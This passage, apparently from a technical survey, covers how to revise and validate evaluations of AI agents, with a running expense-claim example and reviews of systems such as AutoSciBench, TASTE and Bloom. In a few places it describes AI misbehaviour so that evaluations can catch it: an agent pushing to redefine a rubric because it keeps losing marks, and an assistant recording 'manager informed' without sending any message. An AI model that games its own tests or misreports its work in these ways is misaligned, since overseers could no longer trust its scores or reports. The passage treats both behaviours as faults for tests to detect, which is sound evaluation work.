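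To find these tasks, developers can compare agents that did about equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose a group of agents all pass about 60% of the other expense tasks, but on one task, those built on one model pass 80% of the time and those built on another pass only 30%. The policy in that task may be a scan that only one of the models reads well.

Training can also break invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that it would be absurd to say a language model gains "general intelligence" when developers train it to answer legal questions better. A broad benchmark therefore may not measure the same thing in models with different training. A self-improving agent is especially prone to this problem, because it may train on tasks that an author derived from the agent's failures. If the next test has the same style, the agent may pass because it knows the style,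 while an agent without that training still has to read the documents.

When a revision only rewords or translates the tasks, a simpler check is whether the tasks keep their order of difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this check to different language versions of a benchmark that the same models have taken. If the hardest tasks in one version are among the easiest in another, the rewording or translation has probably changed what they measure.

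### Converting scores from one version to another

When one agent has taken both versions, the simplest conversion is *mean equating*. Suppose agent A scores 60% on the old expense test and 50% on the new one. The new version was 10 points harder for A. Agent B has taken only the new version and scored 55%, so the estimate of its score on the old version is

55 + (60 − 50) = 65%.

This assumes that the new version is also 10 points harder for B. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes the method for a large, representative group of people who take both forms. Kolen warns that equating corrects for differences in difficulty, "not for differences in content".

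To see why, suppose that the old test contained only tasks with conflicting documents, and that half of the new test asks the agent to convert foreign currencies. These results would produce the same three scores:

| Agent | Conflicting documents | Currency conversion | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 40% (not taken) | 55% |

Mean equating puts B 5 points ahead of A on the old scale, but B would have been 20 points behind. The developers couldn't tell this from the scores of 60%, 50% and 55%. They would have to look at the two types of task separately or run B on some of the old tasks.

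A single linking agent gives only a rough estimate, even when the content of the two versions matches. With 100 tasks in each version and independent errors in the three scores, the standard error of B's converted score is about 8.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 82%. Adding a constant also fails near the top of the scale, where an agent with 95% on the new test would get 105% on the old one. *Item response theory* avoids this problem by modeling the chance of passing each task from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. In its simplest form, with equally hard tasks within each version, the conversion multiplies the odds of passing by a constant. A's odds were 1.5 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so every agent's odds on the old test are 1.5 times its odds on the new one. B's converted score is then 64.7%, and the other agent's 95% becomes 96.6%. The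 model still assumes that both versions measure the same ability.

Using more agents reduces the error. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every question in a benchmark, so all the models link the parts of the benchmark that are analysed separately.

Often no agent can take both complete versions of a test, perhaps because the company has withdrawn the old agent. The versions can then share some tasks. In Kolen's example, one group averages 72% on the first version and 65% on the shared questions, while another group averages 77% on the second version and 75% on the shared questions. The second group scores 10 points higher than the first on the shared questions, but its score on the second version is only 5 points higher than the first group's score on the first version, so the second version looks about 5 points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable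 oversimplification, but real methods also have to separate the difficulty of the versions from the ability of the groups.

The shared tasks need to be a smaller version of the whole test, with the same mix of question types. Kolen shows this with two groups and two types of question. One group gets 70% of the first type and 80% of the second right, and the other group gets the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75%. But if three-quarters of the shared questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, and so look unequal even though their averages on the whole test are the same. Individual shared tasks may still become easier or harder over time, because, as *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes, a link fitted to all the shared tasks together needs them to be stable only in aggregate.

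Agents can also train on the shared tasks. If B has practised them, it will look more able than it is. Its score on the rest of the new test will then seem low for its ability, so the test will look harder than it is and the conversion will give B too many points. The shared tasks therefore have to be kept out of training.

### Three kinds of revision

Suppose the expense rubric gives a third of its marks for citing the sentence on precedence but doesn't specify whether a clause number counts as a citation, and judges disagree. The company adds a *clarification*, a line that counts clause numbers as citations. This should change verdicts only on answers that gave a clause number without quoting the clause, and judges should agree more often afterwards.

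A *correction* can change many more verdicts. If the rubric wrongly names the June notice as the right document because it is newer, every assistant that followed the March policy fails. Once the company corrects the rubric, the developers should regrade the stored answers, because the old scores were wrong. The precedence clause supports the correction regardless of how well any agent did.

If the company instead decides that employees should get their money within an hour, and gives half the marks for speed, it has *redefined* success. That may be sensible, but the new scores don't measure the old ability any better, so they belong in a new series. The company also has to make this decision itself. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a standard reference chapter on educational testing, cites E. F. Lindquist's 1953 view that a test's objective is "handed down" to the person who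 constructs it, who then has to represent it as exactly as possible. By that standard, an agent can propose clarifications and corrections for others to check, but only the people it works for can change the objective.

The same wording can describe an edit that corrects a test or one that redefines what it measures. For example, dropping the marks for a citation is a correction if the finance staff never use the citation and someone copied the criterion from another rubric by mistake. It is a redefinition if auditors rely on the citation and the agent proposes the change because it keeps losing those marks, even if the proposal calls the requirement outdated.

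### When people change their criteria

All this assumes that somebody knows what the rubric should contain, but Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work it out while grading. They asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and picks the checks that best match the grades. In the standard task, a model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

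The researchers call the changes they saw *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some answers gave "Nike" where others gave "#Nike", and had to rethink what the rule against hashtags meant. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

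Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. But the study was small and had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers from Twitter who had up to 40 minutes with the tool. The study therefore shows that criteria drift occurs, but not how common or how large it is.

There seems to be no direct replication. Later work shows that some changes in people's grades are noise. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators labelled a long series of examples that included 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label again in 61 cases and the other in 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, and the second made only two such changes in total, which doesn't suggest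 a steady change of standard. Any study of criteria drift would benefit from hidden repeats, because without them a change of mind looks the same as inconsistent grading.

### Discovery or loss

A person who changes a criterion after seeing outputs may have learned something about the objective. For example, people at the company may not think to forbid misleading notes to the manager until an assistant writes one. But relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that the strict rule was never important, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. The study had no outside measure to distinguish these explanations.

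Cronbach and Meehl describe how a new measure can legitimately replace the one used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with touch. But observers agreed more about the readings than about what they felt, and the readings made physical regularities clearer, such as the constant melting point of a substance. Eventually a theory explained why mercury expands with heat. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard.

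Similar evidence could justify a new expense criterion. Suppose "the note gives the manager enough information to decide" replaces "the note is polite". If graders agree more often when they apply the new criterion, and it better predicts which decisions the finance department later has to reverse, the change is probably a discovery. Neither result depends on whether the assistant's score went up.

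If the main support for a revision is that the current agent does better under it, the revision may be changing what the test measures. The risk is greater when the agent benefits from the change. To guard against this, people can judge the proposed criterion on old outputs without knowing which agent wrote them or how the change would affect the ranking. They may still decide they want something new after seeing what an agent can do, but they should record that as a new definition of success.

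Agreement among models is poor evidence that they have discovered something. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when one model grades an agent and another grades the grader, their judgments can come to agree while moving away from human judgment. For example, a shared preference for fluent answers over accurate ones can grow stronger at each level of grading.

### Grading the same outputs twice

Developers can check a revised rubric by grading the same saved outputs with the old and new versions, so that any difference in scores comes from the grading and not the agent's answers. They then compare every changed verdict with a protected reference, such as labels from finance staff that neither the agent nor the author of the new rubric can edit or consult while writing.

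Suppose the developers grade 200 stored answers:

| | New rubric passes | New rubric fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric passes | 111 | 9 |
| Old rubric fails | 15 | 65 |

The pass rate rises only from 60% to 63%, but 24 verdicts have changed. If the new rubric matches the reference on 18 of them and the old rubric matches it on the other 6, the revision helps overall, but the six new errors need an explanation. If the revision was a clarification about clause numbers, the developers should check that all 24 answers gave a clause number, because a changed verdict on any other answer is a side effect. Both rubrics can make the same mistake, so the developers should also compare a sample of the 176 unchanged verdicts with the reference.

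The comparison also works when the rubric stays the same and a new model takes over as judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Newer judges were not consistently harsher, and each pair differed in its own way:

- Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. Recalibration can repair most of a shift like this in the average, though a simple linear correction explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals moved.
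- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single correction can convert such scores, so developers have to regrade everything or keep the old judge.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, while still writing specific comments about each one. Zhang and Yang recommend not using a judge in this condition.

The average alone would have made the Mistral judge look merely more lenient. Evaluators also need to run one version twice, because a judge's results can vary between runs. Replacing the Qwen judge with a new version changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, only 12 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. Replacing the Gemma judge changed 39%, which was 35 points more than a rerun.

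Frozen outputs can also reveal unannounced changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a company that sees its product's scores fall and can't tell whether the product or the judge has changed. Li's system regularly has the current judge regrade an anchor set of human-labeled answers. Because the answers and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between its grades and the labels must come from the judge. If the product's scores fall while the gap stays steady, the product is probably worse.

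In 60 of Li's test runs, one model silently replaced another as judge. The system detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. When the change was a new, stricter grading prompt, the system correctly attributed it to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. It uses a statistical test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however often developers check the results. By contrast, the common practice of running an ordinary 5% test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. If the product and the judge change at about the same time, Li's rule reports only the change in the judge.

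### What frozen outputs cannot show

Two versions of a rubric can give the same verdict on every answer in an anchor set and still measure different things. Suppose the old rubric requires the assistant to have told the manager about a claim, and the new one requires the assistant's record to show that it did. The record is accurate in all 200 anchor answers, so the verdicts are identical. If an assistant later learns to write "manager informed" without sending a message, it will fail under the old rubric but pass under the new one.

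If two versions of a test agree on all 200 randomly chosen answers in an anchor set, we can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 1.5% of answers of that kind. But a self-improving agent may stop producing answers of that kind, and pressure to raise its score can push it towards behaviour that the anchor set doesn't contain. The comparison puts no limit on how often the two versions disagree about that behaviour.

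Zhang and Yang observed a milder form of the problem. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, 12.5% of the verdicts changed on their 48 anchor proposals, but 33% changed on the wider pool. Zhang and Yang had chosen half of the anchors as clearly sound or clearly flawed, which probably left fewer borderline cases than usual. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors than on the pool.

Developers can reduce the problem by regularly adding the newest agent's outputs to the anchor set, especially surprising ones and deliberate near misses, and having trusted people label them. They should also keep the original anchors and report results for them separately, or the anchor set will become a changing test. After a redefinition, the old labels can still show how much has changed, but they no longer show what counts as correct, so the new rubric needs new labels.

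Regrading has a similar limit when the criteria change during a search for better agents, as they do in the Red Queen Gödel Machine and MetaRubric. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, that regrading earlier candidates under the revised criteria makes their scores comparable, but that the revised criteria still need to be validated. If a new rubric wrongly rewards long answers, regrading every candidate with it will produce a consistent ranking by length.

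### Changing the mix of tasks

A revision can change a test's average score even if it leaves every existing task and criterion unchanged. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains that the share of tasks someone of a given ability can expect to get right depends on how difficulty is spread across the test. An author that turns the agent's failures into new tasks shifts this spread toward what the agent finds hard.

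Suppose 80% of the expense assistant's original tasks are simple claims and 20% involve conflicting documents. After some failures, the author changes the mix to half and half. The developers then train the assistant on the new mix:

| | Simple claims | Conflicting documents | Original mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| After training | 84% | 60% | 79.2% | 72% |

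The average fell from 80% to 72% mostly because the mix of claims changed, so the fall is a poor measure of the training's effect. After training, the assistant scored 7 points higher on the new mix. It scored almost a point lower on the original mix, because it got worse at the simple claims that make up most of that mix. If the original mix reflects the claims the company receives, employees would see slightly more mistakes than before.

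Developers should therefore report results on both mixes, along with the pass rate for each type of task. If the test contains every type, they can calculate the average for any mix from these pass rates without extra runs. But the estimate becomes unreliable when a common type has only a few tasks left. If the new test contains five simple claims, one more failure among them lowers the estimate for the original mix by 16 points.

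Reweighting cannot place a new type of task on the old scale. For example, if the author adds claims with three conflicting documents, the original mix has no weight for them and the old results have no pass rate. If the developers still have the old agent, they can run it on the new tasks. Otherwise, they have to report the new type separately and start its record from that point.

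## Systems that turn failures into new, checked tasks

An author that shifts a test towards what an agent finds hard has to decide which new tasks are worth adding. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) treats this decision as an optimisation problem. It defines the goals of a good test as formulas and uses a language model to search for the test that scores highest on them.

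### AutoBencher: searching for a good test

The user names a field, such as history, and the system looks for a promising topic within it, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution. It rates each topic by how a group of existing models perform on questions about it:

- *Difficulty* is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- *Separability* is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean.
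- *Novelty* is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and those predicted from their results on older tests.
- *Salience* is a yes-or-no condition. A history topic counts as important if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

The system picks the salient topic with the highest novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. For example, if three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a topic, its difficulty is 0.30 and its separability is 0.067. With a novelty of 0.4, its total is 1.37.

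In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, and another model, the solver, answers them. GPT-4 sees the solver's accuracy on every earlier topic before it proposes more, so it can move away from subjects the solver knows well. It can also use resources that the solver can't, such as a Wikipedia article or a Python mathematics library, to write questions it could not reliably answer alone. A run costs about $15.

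The best model's error rate was 10% on human-made history tests and 44% on AutoBencher's. When AutoBencher ran without feedback from earlier rounds, the error rate was only 26%. The search also found weaknesses that broad tests had not revealed. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism. Li and colleagues write that the improvements hold in every field, but their results table shows the error rate on multilingual questions falling from 61% to 11%.

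The difficulty formula can't separate hard questions from ones with wrong answer keys, since both lower accuracy. Crowdworkers found that about 5% of the answers were wrong overall, and 6.7% in history, so wrong keys can explain only a small part of the 44%.

### The Self-Challenging Agent: tasks that carry their own tests

AutoBencher's questions have short answers, but an agent's work may end in a changed database or a sent message. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) have the author explore an environment with its tools and then write a task in four parts. For the expense assistant, they could be:

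- The *instruction* asks the assistant to settle the €52 taxi claim. By itself it guarantees nothing, since the request might be impossible or its success a matter of opinion.
- The *verification function* is a program that looks up whether the claim is waiting for the manager. It rules out tasks whose success no program can determine.
- The *solution* is a series of actions that must pass the verification function. It rules out tasks that the tools cannot complete, and checks that reject the author's own correct answer.
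- The *failure cases* are wrong attempts, such as paying the claim at once, that must not pass. They rule out checks that accept almost anything.

A computer can run the last three parts against each other and discard any task where they disagree, but it can't check the instruction this way. If the solution uses a claim number that the instruction never mentions and the tools can't find, all the tests will pass even though no solver will be able to do the task. This check also misses the model's misunderstandings, because the same model writes all four parts.

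### AutoSciBench: closing shortcuts

A solver may also reach the right answer without using the ability that the task is meant to test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, look for such shortcuts in the records of solvers' attempts. Their system writes data-analysis tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, as follows:

1. An agent writes a *concept*, which names a scientific domain, a type of data and the operations that the solver should have to perform. It draws on existing benchmarks and on methods from published research.
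2. It turns the concept into a *recipe*, a plan for the data, the question and the calculation of the answer. The recipe also settles what the question will reveal and what the solver must find in the data.
3. It creates the data files, computes the answer with code and writes the question.
4. Three solvers attempt the task independently, without seeing the answer.
5. A judge reads the solvers' records and decides whether the question has a unique, checkable answer. It rates the task easy if all three solvers succeed, moderate if some do, and hard if none do.
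6. If the task is not both checkable and hard, the agent uses the judge's feedback to revise the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it changes the concept. It stops after ten rounds at most.
7. The agent records which designs allowed shortcuts and which changes helped, and uses these notes when it proposes later concepts.

One task used molecular barcodes, short DNA sequences that biologists attach to molecules before copying them, so they can count the originals later. In the first version, the solver only had to count the distinct barcodes. The revised data contained sequencing errors, as real data do, so one barcode could appear in several slightly different forms. All three solvers still counted every distinct sequence and got the wrong answer.

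A new recipe can remove a shortcut without changing the ability a task measures. If a new concept changes that ability, a lower score doesn't mean the task is now a better test of the original one.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write 50 tasks per field. The table gives the average accuracy of ten solvers.

| Field | Human-made tasks | Written by Opus 4.8 | Written by GPT-5.6 Sol |
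|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 79.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Materials science | 95.7% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Clinical imaging | not comparable | 71.1% | 74.5% |

The paper's headline falls of 22.4 and 25.5 percentage points are for tasks written by Opus 4.8. For tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the falls are 5.7 and 18.1 points. The biology comparison is also a little inexact, because several scores on the human-made tasks come from a public leaderboard where solvers used different or unreported reasoning settings.

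The tasks Opus 4.8 wrote were also hard for other developers' models. In biology, scores fell by an average of 24 points for the five Claude models and 21 for the five OpenAI models. In materials science, they fell by 32 and 19 points. The new tasks also separated the solvers better. Every solver scored between 93% and 98% on the human-made materials tasks, while scores on the Opus 4.8 tasks ranged from 21% to 90%.

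But the search for hard tasks also favours faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the author's answers are wrong, no solver ever matches a wrong answer, and all three solvers fail on 20% of the sound tasks. Then 21% of the tasks rated hard will have wrong answers. The judge should remove some of these, but during refinement the same model serves as author, solver and judge.

The strongest solvers' scores give a rough upper limit on such faults. Claude Opus 5 scored 90% on the materials tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87%. Unless these solvers make the same mistakes as Opus 4.8, no more than about a tenth of the tasks can have wrong answers. If so, most of the fall in the average must reflect real difficulty for weaker solvers. In biology, where the best score was 81%, up to about a fifth of the tasks could be faulty.

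Three attempts are also too few to show reliably that a task is hard. A solver that gets a task right half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing all three attempts, which makes the task look hard. If the agent produces ten such versions, the chance that at least one looks hard is 74%. In a comparison on materials science, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35% of attempts at tasks it had written using notes from earlier tasks, and in 67% of attempts at tasks it had written without them. On the main set of materials tasks, which it also wrote with notes, it succeeded in 62%. The two sets written with notes may differ, but selecting tasks that looked hard by chance would produce a gap in this direction.

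Kim and colleagues also report higher average quality for the generated tasks in all three fields, but this is weak evidence, partly because the ratings came from the two models that wrote the tasks. In materials science, their rating for whether a question has a definite, checkable answer fell from 4.76 out of 5 for human-made tasks to 3.49 for those by Opus 4.8. The overall average rose only because the models rated the new tasks as more useful and better suited to agents. They also gave the human-made biology tasks 2.43 for checkability, although GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, which would hardly be possible if the questions lacked definite answers.

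### TASTE: covering more ways of using tools

Even a hard test can require the same few sequences of actions over and over. In τ²-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. People who write such tests usually invent a story and then work out which tools the agent needs, so the test covers only the combinations they thought of. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first chooses a sequence of tools and then writes a story that requires it.

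Most random sequences make no sense, for example because they change a booking after cancelling it. The system therefore learns from a language model's verdicts on whether sampled sequences are plausible. It gives each possible next tool a weight proportional to

S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ,

where S⁺ is how often that tool followed the previous two tools in plausible sequences, S⁻ is the same for implausible ones, and λ sets how strongly the implausible ones count. Suppose that after some pair of tools, "change booking" makes up 2% of the plausible continuations and 20% of the implausible ones, while "issue voucher" makes up 30% and 10%. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.1 and 3, so the system is 30 times as likely to choose the voucher.

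The trained sampler produced plausible airline sequences 87% of the time, compared with 7% for random choice. The sampler was both trained and scored on a language model's verdicts, so these figures show that it learned to match those verdicts, not that customers would need the sequences.

The system then samples 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and keeps a central example from each group. For each example, a model writes a customer's request and the necessary database records. Finally, another model makes the task harder by having the customer give vague or mistaken information, or by adding decoys such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

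The gold sequences, the tool calls in the reference solutions, became much more varied. One measure of variety, the share of distinct runs of two to six tools, rose by up to 111%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE. But a more varied test isn't necessarily more representative, since it can give rare requests too much weight.

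TASTE also checks for instructions that leave out something the solver needs. A verifier agent gets the reference actions in shuffled order, with some details missing, and has to complete the task by talking to the customer. Keren and colleagues tested this check on existing tasks that other researchers had corrected. Of the tasks it accepted, all the airline tasks and 97% of the retail tasks were valid. Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes "is almost certainly valid".

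This conclusion depends on how many of the tasks being checked are invalid. Only 9 of the 86 retail tasks were invalid, and the reported rates imply that the check accepted about two of them. If half of a new batch were invalid and the rates stayed the same, only about 79% of the accepted tasks would be valid. The airline result is based on only eight invalid tasks. Keren and colleagues also read all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and judged them all valid.

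The researchers tried 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer in each of three domains. Accuracy fell in 31 of the 33 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. According to the abstract, Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but the 0.28 is the rate of passing an airline task three times in a row, which was 0.68 on the original tasks. For single attempts, the five scores in the 0.82–0.94 range fell to 0.44–0.61.

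Part of this fall comes from the difficult customers and the decoys. Making the tasks harder while keeping the same tool sequences reduced two agents' success rates by 36–55%. Coping with a confused customer may well be part of the job, but it is a different ability from combining tools in unfamiliar ways, so developers should report results from before and after making the tasks harder.

### Bloom: building a test from a description of behaviour

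Developers may also want to know how an agent tends to behave, for example whether the expense assistant gives in when an employee complains. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool from Anthropic that builds such a test from a written description and, optionally, some example conversations. It has four stages:

1. *Understanding.* An agent explains how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
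2. *Ideation.* It invents scenarios, including the user, the tools and the instructions that the tested model will receive. One might feature an employee who says the rent is due and the taxi money can't wait.
3. *Rollout.* An agent plays the employee and makes up the tools' responses. It continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a length limit.
4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and another model summarises the results.

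The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Because the agent playing the employee tries to provoke the behaviour, this share doesn't estimate how often the assistant would give in during ordinary work.

To test the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the judges they tried, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Rank correlation also doesn't detect a constant bias. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the same order but push more conversations over the threshold of 7. The researchers therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately, and found that agreement was best for low and high scores. They had refined the judge's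 instructions using earlier mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and had labelled the conversations themselves, so outsiders might agree with the judge less.

They also instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery or growing cheerfulness, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. It succeeded for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This was a fairly easy test, because Bloom received the same description of the trait as the model instructed to show it.

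Results depended on which model ran the conversations. When the trait tested was growing cheerfulness, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about six points with Opus 4.1 running the conversations and one point with GPT-5. Another test measured whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging. The ranking also changed with how much the evaluator reasoned, though Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting.

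Gupta and colleagues do not recommend Bloom for deciding whether code works or whether an agent finished a task. Bloom could measure how readily the expense assistant gives in, but a verifier should check whether the assistant applied the right policy.

### Checks on a new task

Developers can test a verifier before they trust any score from it. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, a guide from December 2026, includes quality assurance with *control submissions* among its recommendations for rubrics. In general, a control is an answer whose correct verdict the developers already know. For the taxi claim, they could use these:

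| Control | Correct verdict | Fault revealed by the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the manager through the approval form | Pass | The check rejects the reference solution |
| Asks the manager by email, which the company also allows | Pass | The check accepts only one correct method |
| Does nothing | Fail | The check rewards an untouched claim |
| Pays the €52 | Fail | The check ignores the decision |
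| Records "manager informed" but sends no message | Fail | The check trusts the assistant's own record |

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) requires an existing benchmark's grader to accept both the reference solution and a legitimate alternative spelling of a required output. Alternative solutions are a more demanding test of a grader than the reference, because the grader's author may have written it to fit their own solution. For *AGIBenchmark* (2026), four reviewers wrote other legitimate solutions to find scoring that was too strict.

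A task's verifier must also reject wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026) reports that an existing benchmark has 24 airline tasks whose reference solutions change nothing in the database. On 23 of them, the verifier doesn't require the agent to tell the customer anything either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. On another 33 tasks, the verifier rejects an agent that does nothing but accepts at least one attempt that is almost correct but still wrong.

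The most informative wrong answers are plausible ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, describes 14 planned control programs, eight of them invalid. Four of the invalid programs passed tests of their individual components and failed only when the verifier checked the whole application. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide published by the AI company Hugging Face, covers a task on fitting curves to laboratory measurements. According to a Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that skipped the fitting and read off the heights of the peaks found the expected ratio in all eight tasks. The guide's builders then added a check of the fitted values. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents that write verifiers may also test a draft on answers that they intend it to pass or fail.

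Another check looks for leaked answers, which a solver could copy instead of doing the work. *LoopArena* (2026) checks that a model's input contains no solution code, final scores or later events from the run behind the task. Later events are a particular risk when an author starts from a recorded failure. If the taxi claim's file still contains the finance department's correction, the assistant can read what it should have done. The grading files also need protection, so AutoBenchmark, described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), requires agents to return them with every byte unchanged.

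A passing reference solution doesn't prove that a solver can do the task, because the author may know something the solver can't find out, or the environment may have changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited recorded failures and traced seven of them (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release.

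A pilot run can also show why solvers fail. Before finalizing its tasks, *AGIBenchmark* ran them with a small model that it left out of the final comparison. The run found no faults in the task code, but found two error messages that didn't explain how to correct a rejected request. In the curve-fitting example, one model produced no results file in 11 of its 13 failures, though its score alone would have suggested that it was bad at fitting curves.

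A grader should give the same verdict each time it grades the same outcome. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* requires that two calls to the grader agree, that the order in which it scores runs doesn't affect the verdicts, and that grading doesn't change the state being graded. For example, if a verifier closed the approval request while looking it up, the taxi claim would pass the first time and then fail. Verdicts can still differ between separate attempts by the solver, since an agent can succeed at a sound task once and fail it the next time.

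The last check is for duplicates, which make one ability count several times. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) requires each new benchmark to differ from the others for the same failure in its domain, data source, scoring or form of interaction. For individual tasks, AutoDataBench rejects renamed copies and TASTE discards repeated tool sequences. However, neither wording nor tool order is enough to show whether two tasks test the same ability. Two claims may need the same tools but test different policies, and an assistant uses the same ability whether it reads the policy before or after the claim.

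### What the builders chose

Papers on most of these systems report success on a property the system selected for. AutoBencher's formula rewards difficulty, and AutoSciBench favours the hardest version of each task. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini 3 over GPT-5.2 to make their tasks harder because it reduced success rates more. We should therefore expect harder tests if the searches work at all, but harder tests don't show that the new scores better predict how agents will perform for their users.

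How hard the new tasks look also depends on what they are compared with. The ten solvers averaged nearly 96% on AutoSciBench's human-made materials tasks, so almost any new test would have looked harder. Neither AutoSciBench nor TASTE asked people to write difficult tasks on the same budget, which was $22 to $114 per task for AutoSciBench and about $2.50 for TASTE's task-writing stage. It's therefore unclear whether the automatic author writes better tasks than a person would or was just given different instructions.

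*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) maps 14,767 papers on evaluation resources and finds growing use of language models as graders. Wang asks whether more evaluation of this kind provides more independent evidence or repeats the blind spots of the models involved. A company that used one of these systems for its expense test could check this on a small scale by giving finance staff a random sample of the accepted tasks without the answers, having them settle the claims, and measuring how often they agreed with the answer key.

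## Trials that score agents as test writers

The builders of these systems judged them mostly by how hard the new tests were. Researchers can also measure how well agents write tests by giving several agents the same writing job and grading the results by rules fixed beforehand. They ran a number of such trials in 2026, with jobs ranging from a single training task to a complete benchmark, and the agents struggled with most of them.

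### One task aimed at one model's weaknesses

Luo and colleagues' AutoDataBench trial imitates the work of a team that produces training data. The team runs a model on some tasks, looks at where it went wrong and writes new tasks that bring out the same weaknesses. Each new task must pass a quality check before any training takes place.

In the trial, an agent gets 45 minutes to write one such task. It starts from an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is always the *target model* (the model to be improved). Each agent writes two new tasks from each of 24 starting tasks, which cover command-line work, scientific computing and office workflows.

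Another model, Claude Opus 5, has already read the same records and listed the behaviours they show, about five per task. Of the 125 behaviours, 86 come from failures, 20 from attempts that went wrong and recovered, and 19 from points that every attempt handled correctly but where a tempting alternative would have failed. For the taxi claim, the list might include going by the date of the documents and opening last year's policy before finding the current one. The author never sees the list and has to draw its own conclusions from the records. It can check that a draft's reference solution passes the draft's verifier and have the target model attempt the draft, but it may not call any other model.

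The score for a delivered task is

score = gate × difficulty × coverage.

The gate is 0 if the task has any of these eight defects, and 1 otherwise:

- The verifier never checks whether the result is right. It may only look for a file in the correct format.
- A solver can find the answer without doing the task.
- No solution can pass the verifier.
- The task is the original with new names and numbers.
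- The author copied the task or its answer from somewhere else.
- The author called a forbidden model.
- The author delivered no task, or more than one.
- Another task from the same run poses the same problem.

Renamed copies were the hardest defect to catch. In an early run, the judge accepted tasks whose instructions differed from the original only in their nouns. Luo and colleagues then added a program that lists every difference between the two instructions, and a task now fails if all the differences are renamings. A task can still reuse much of the original's text and pass. One accepted task about unpaid invoices shared 62% of its words with the original, but it also required date arithmetic and a policy that the original didn't have.

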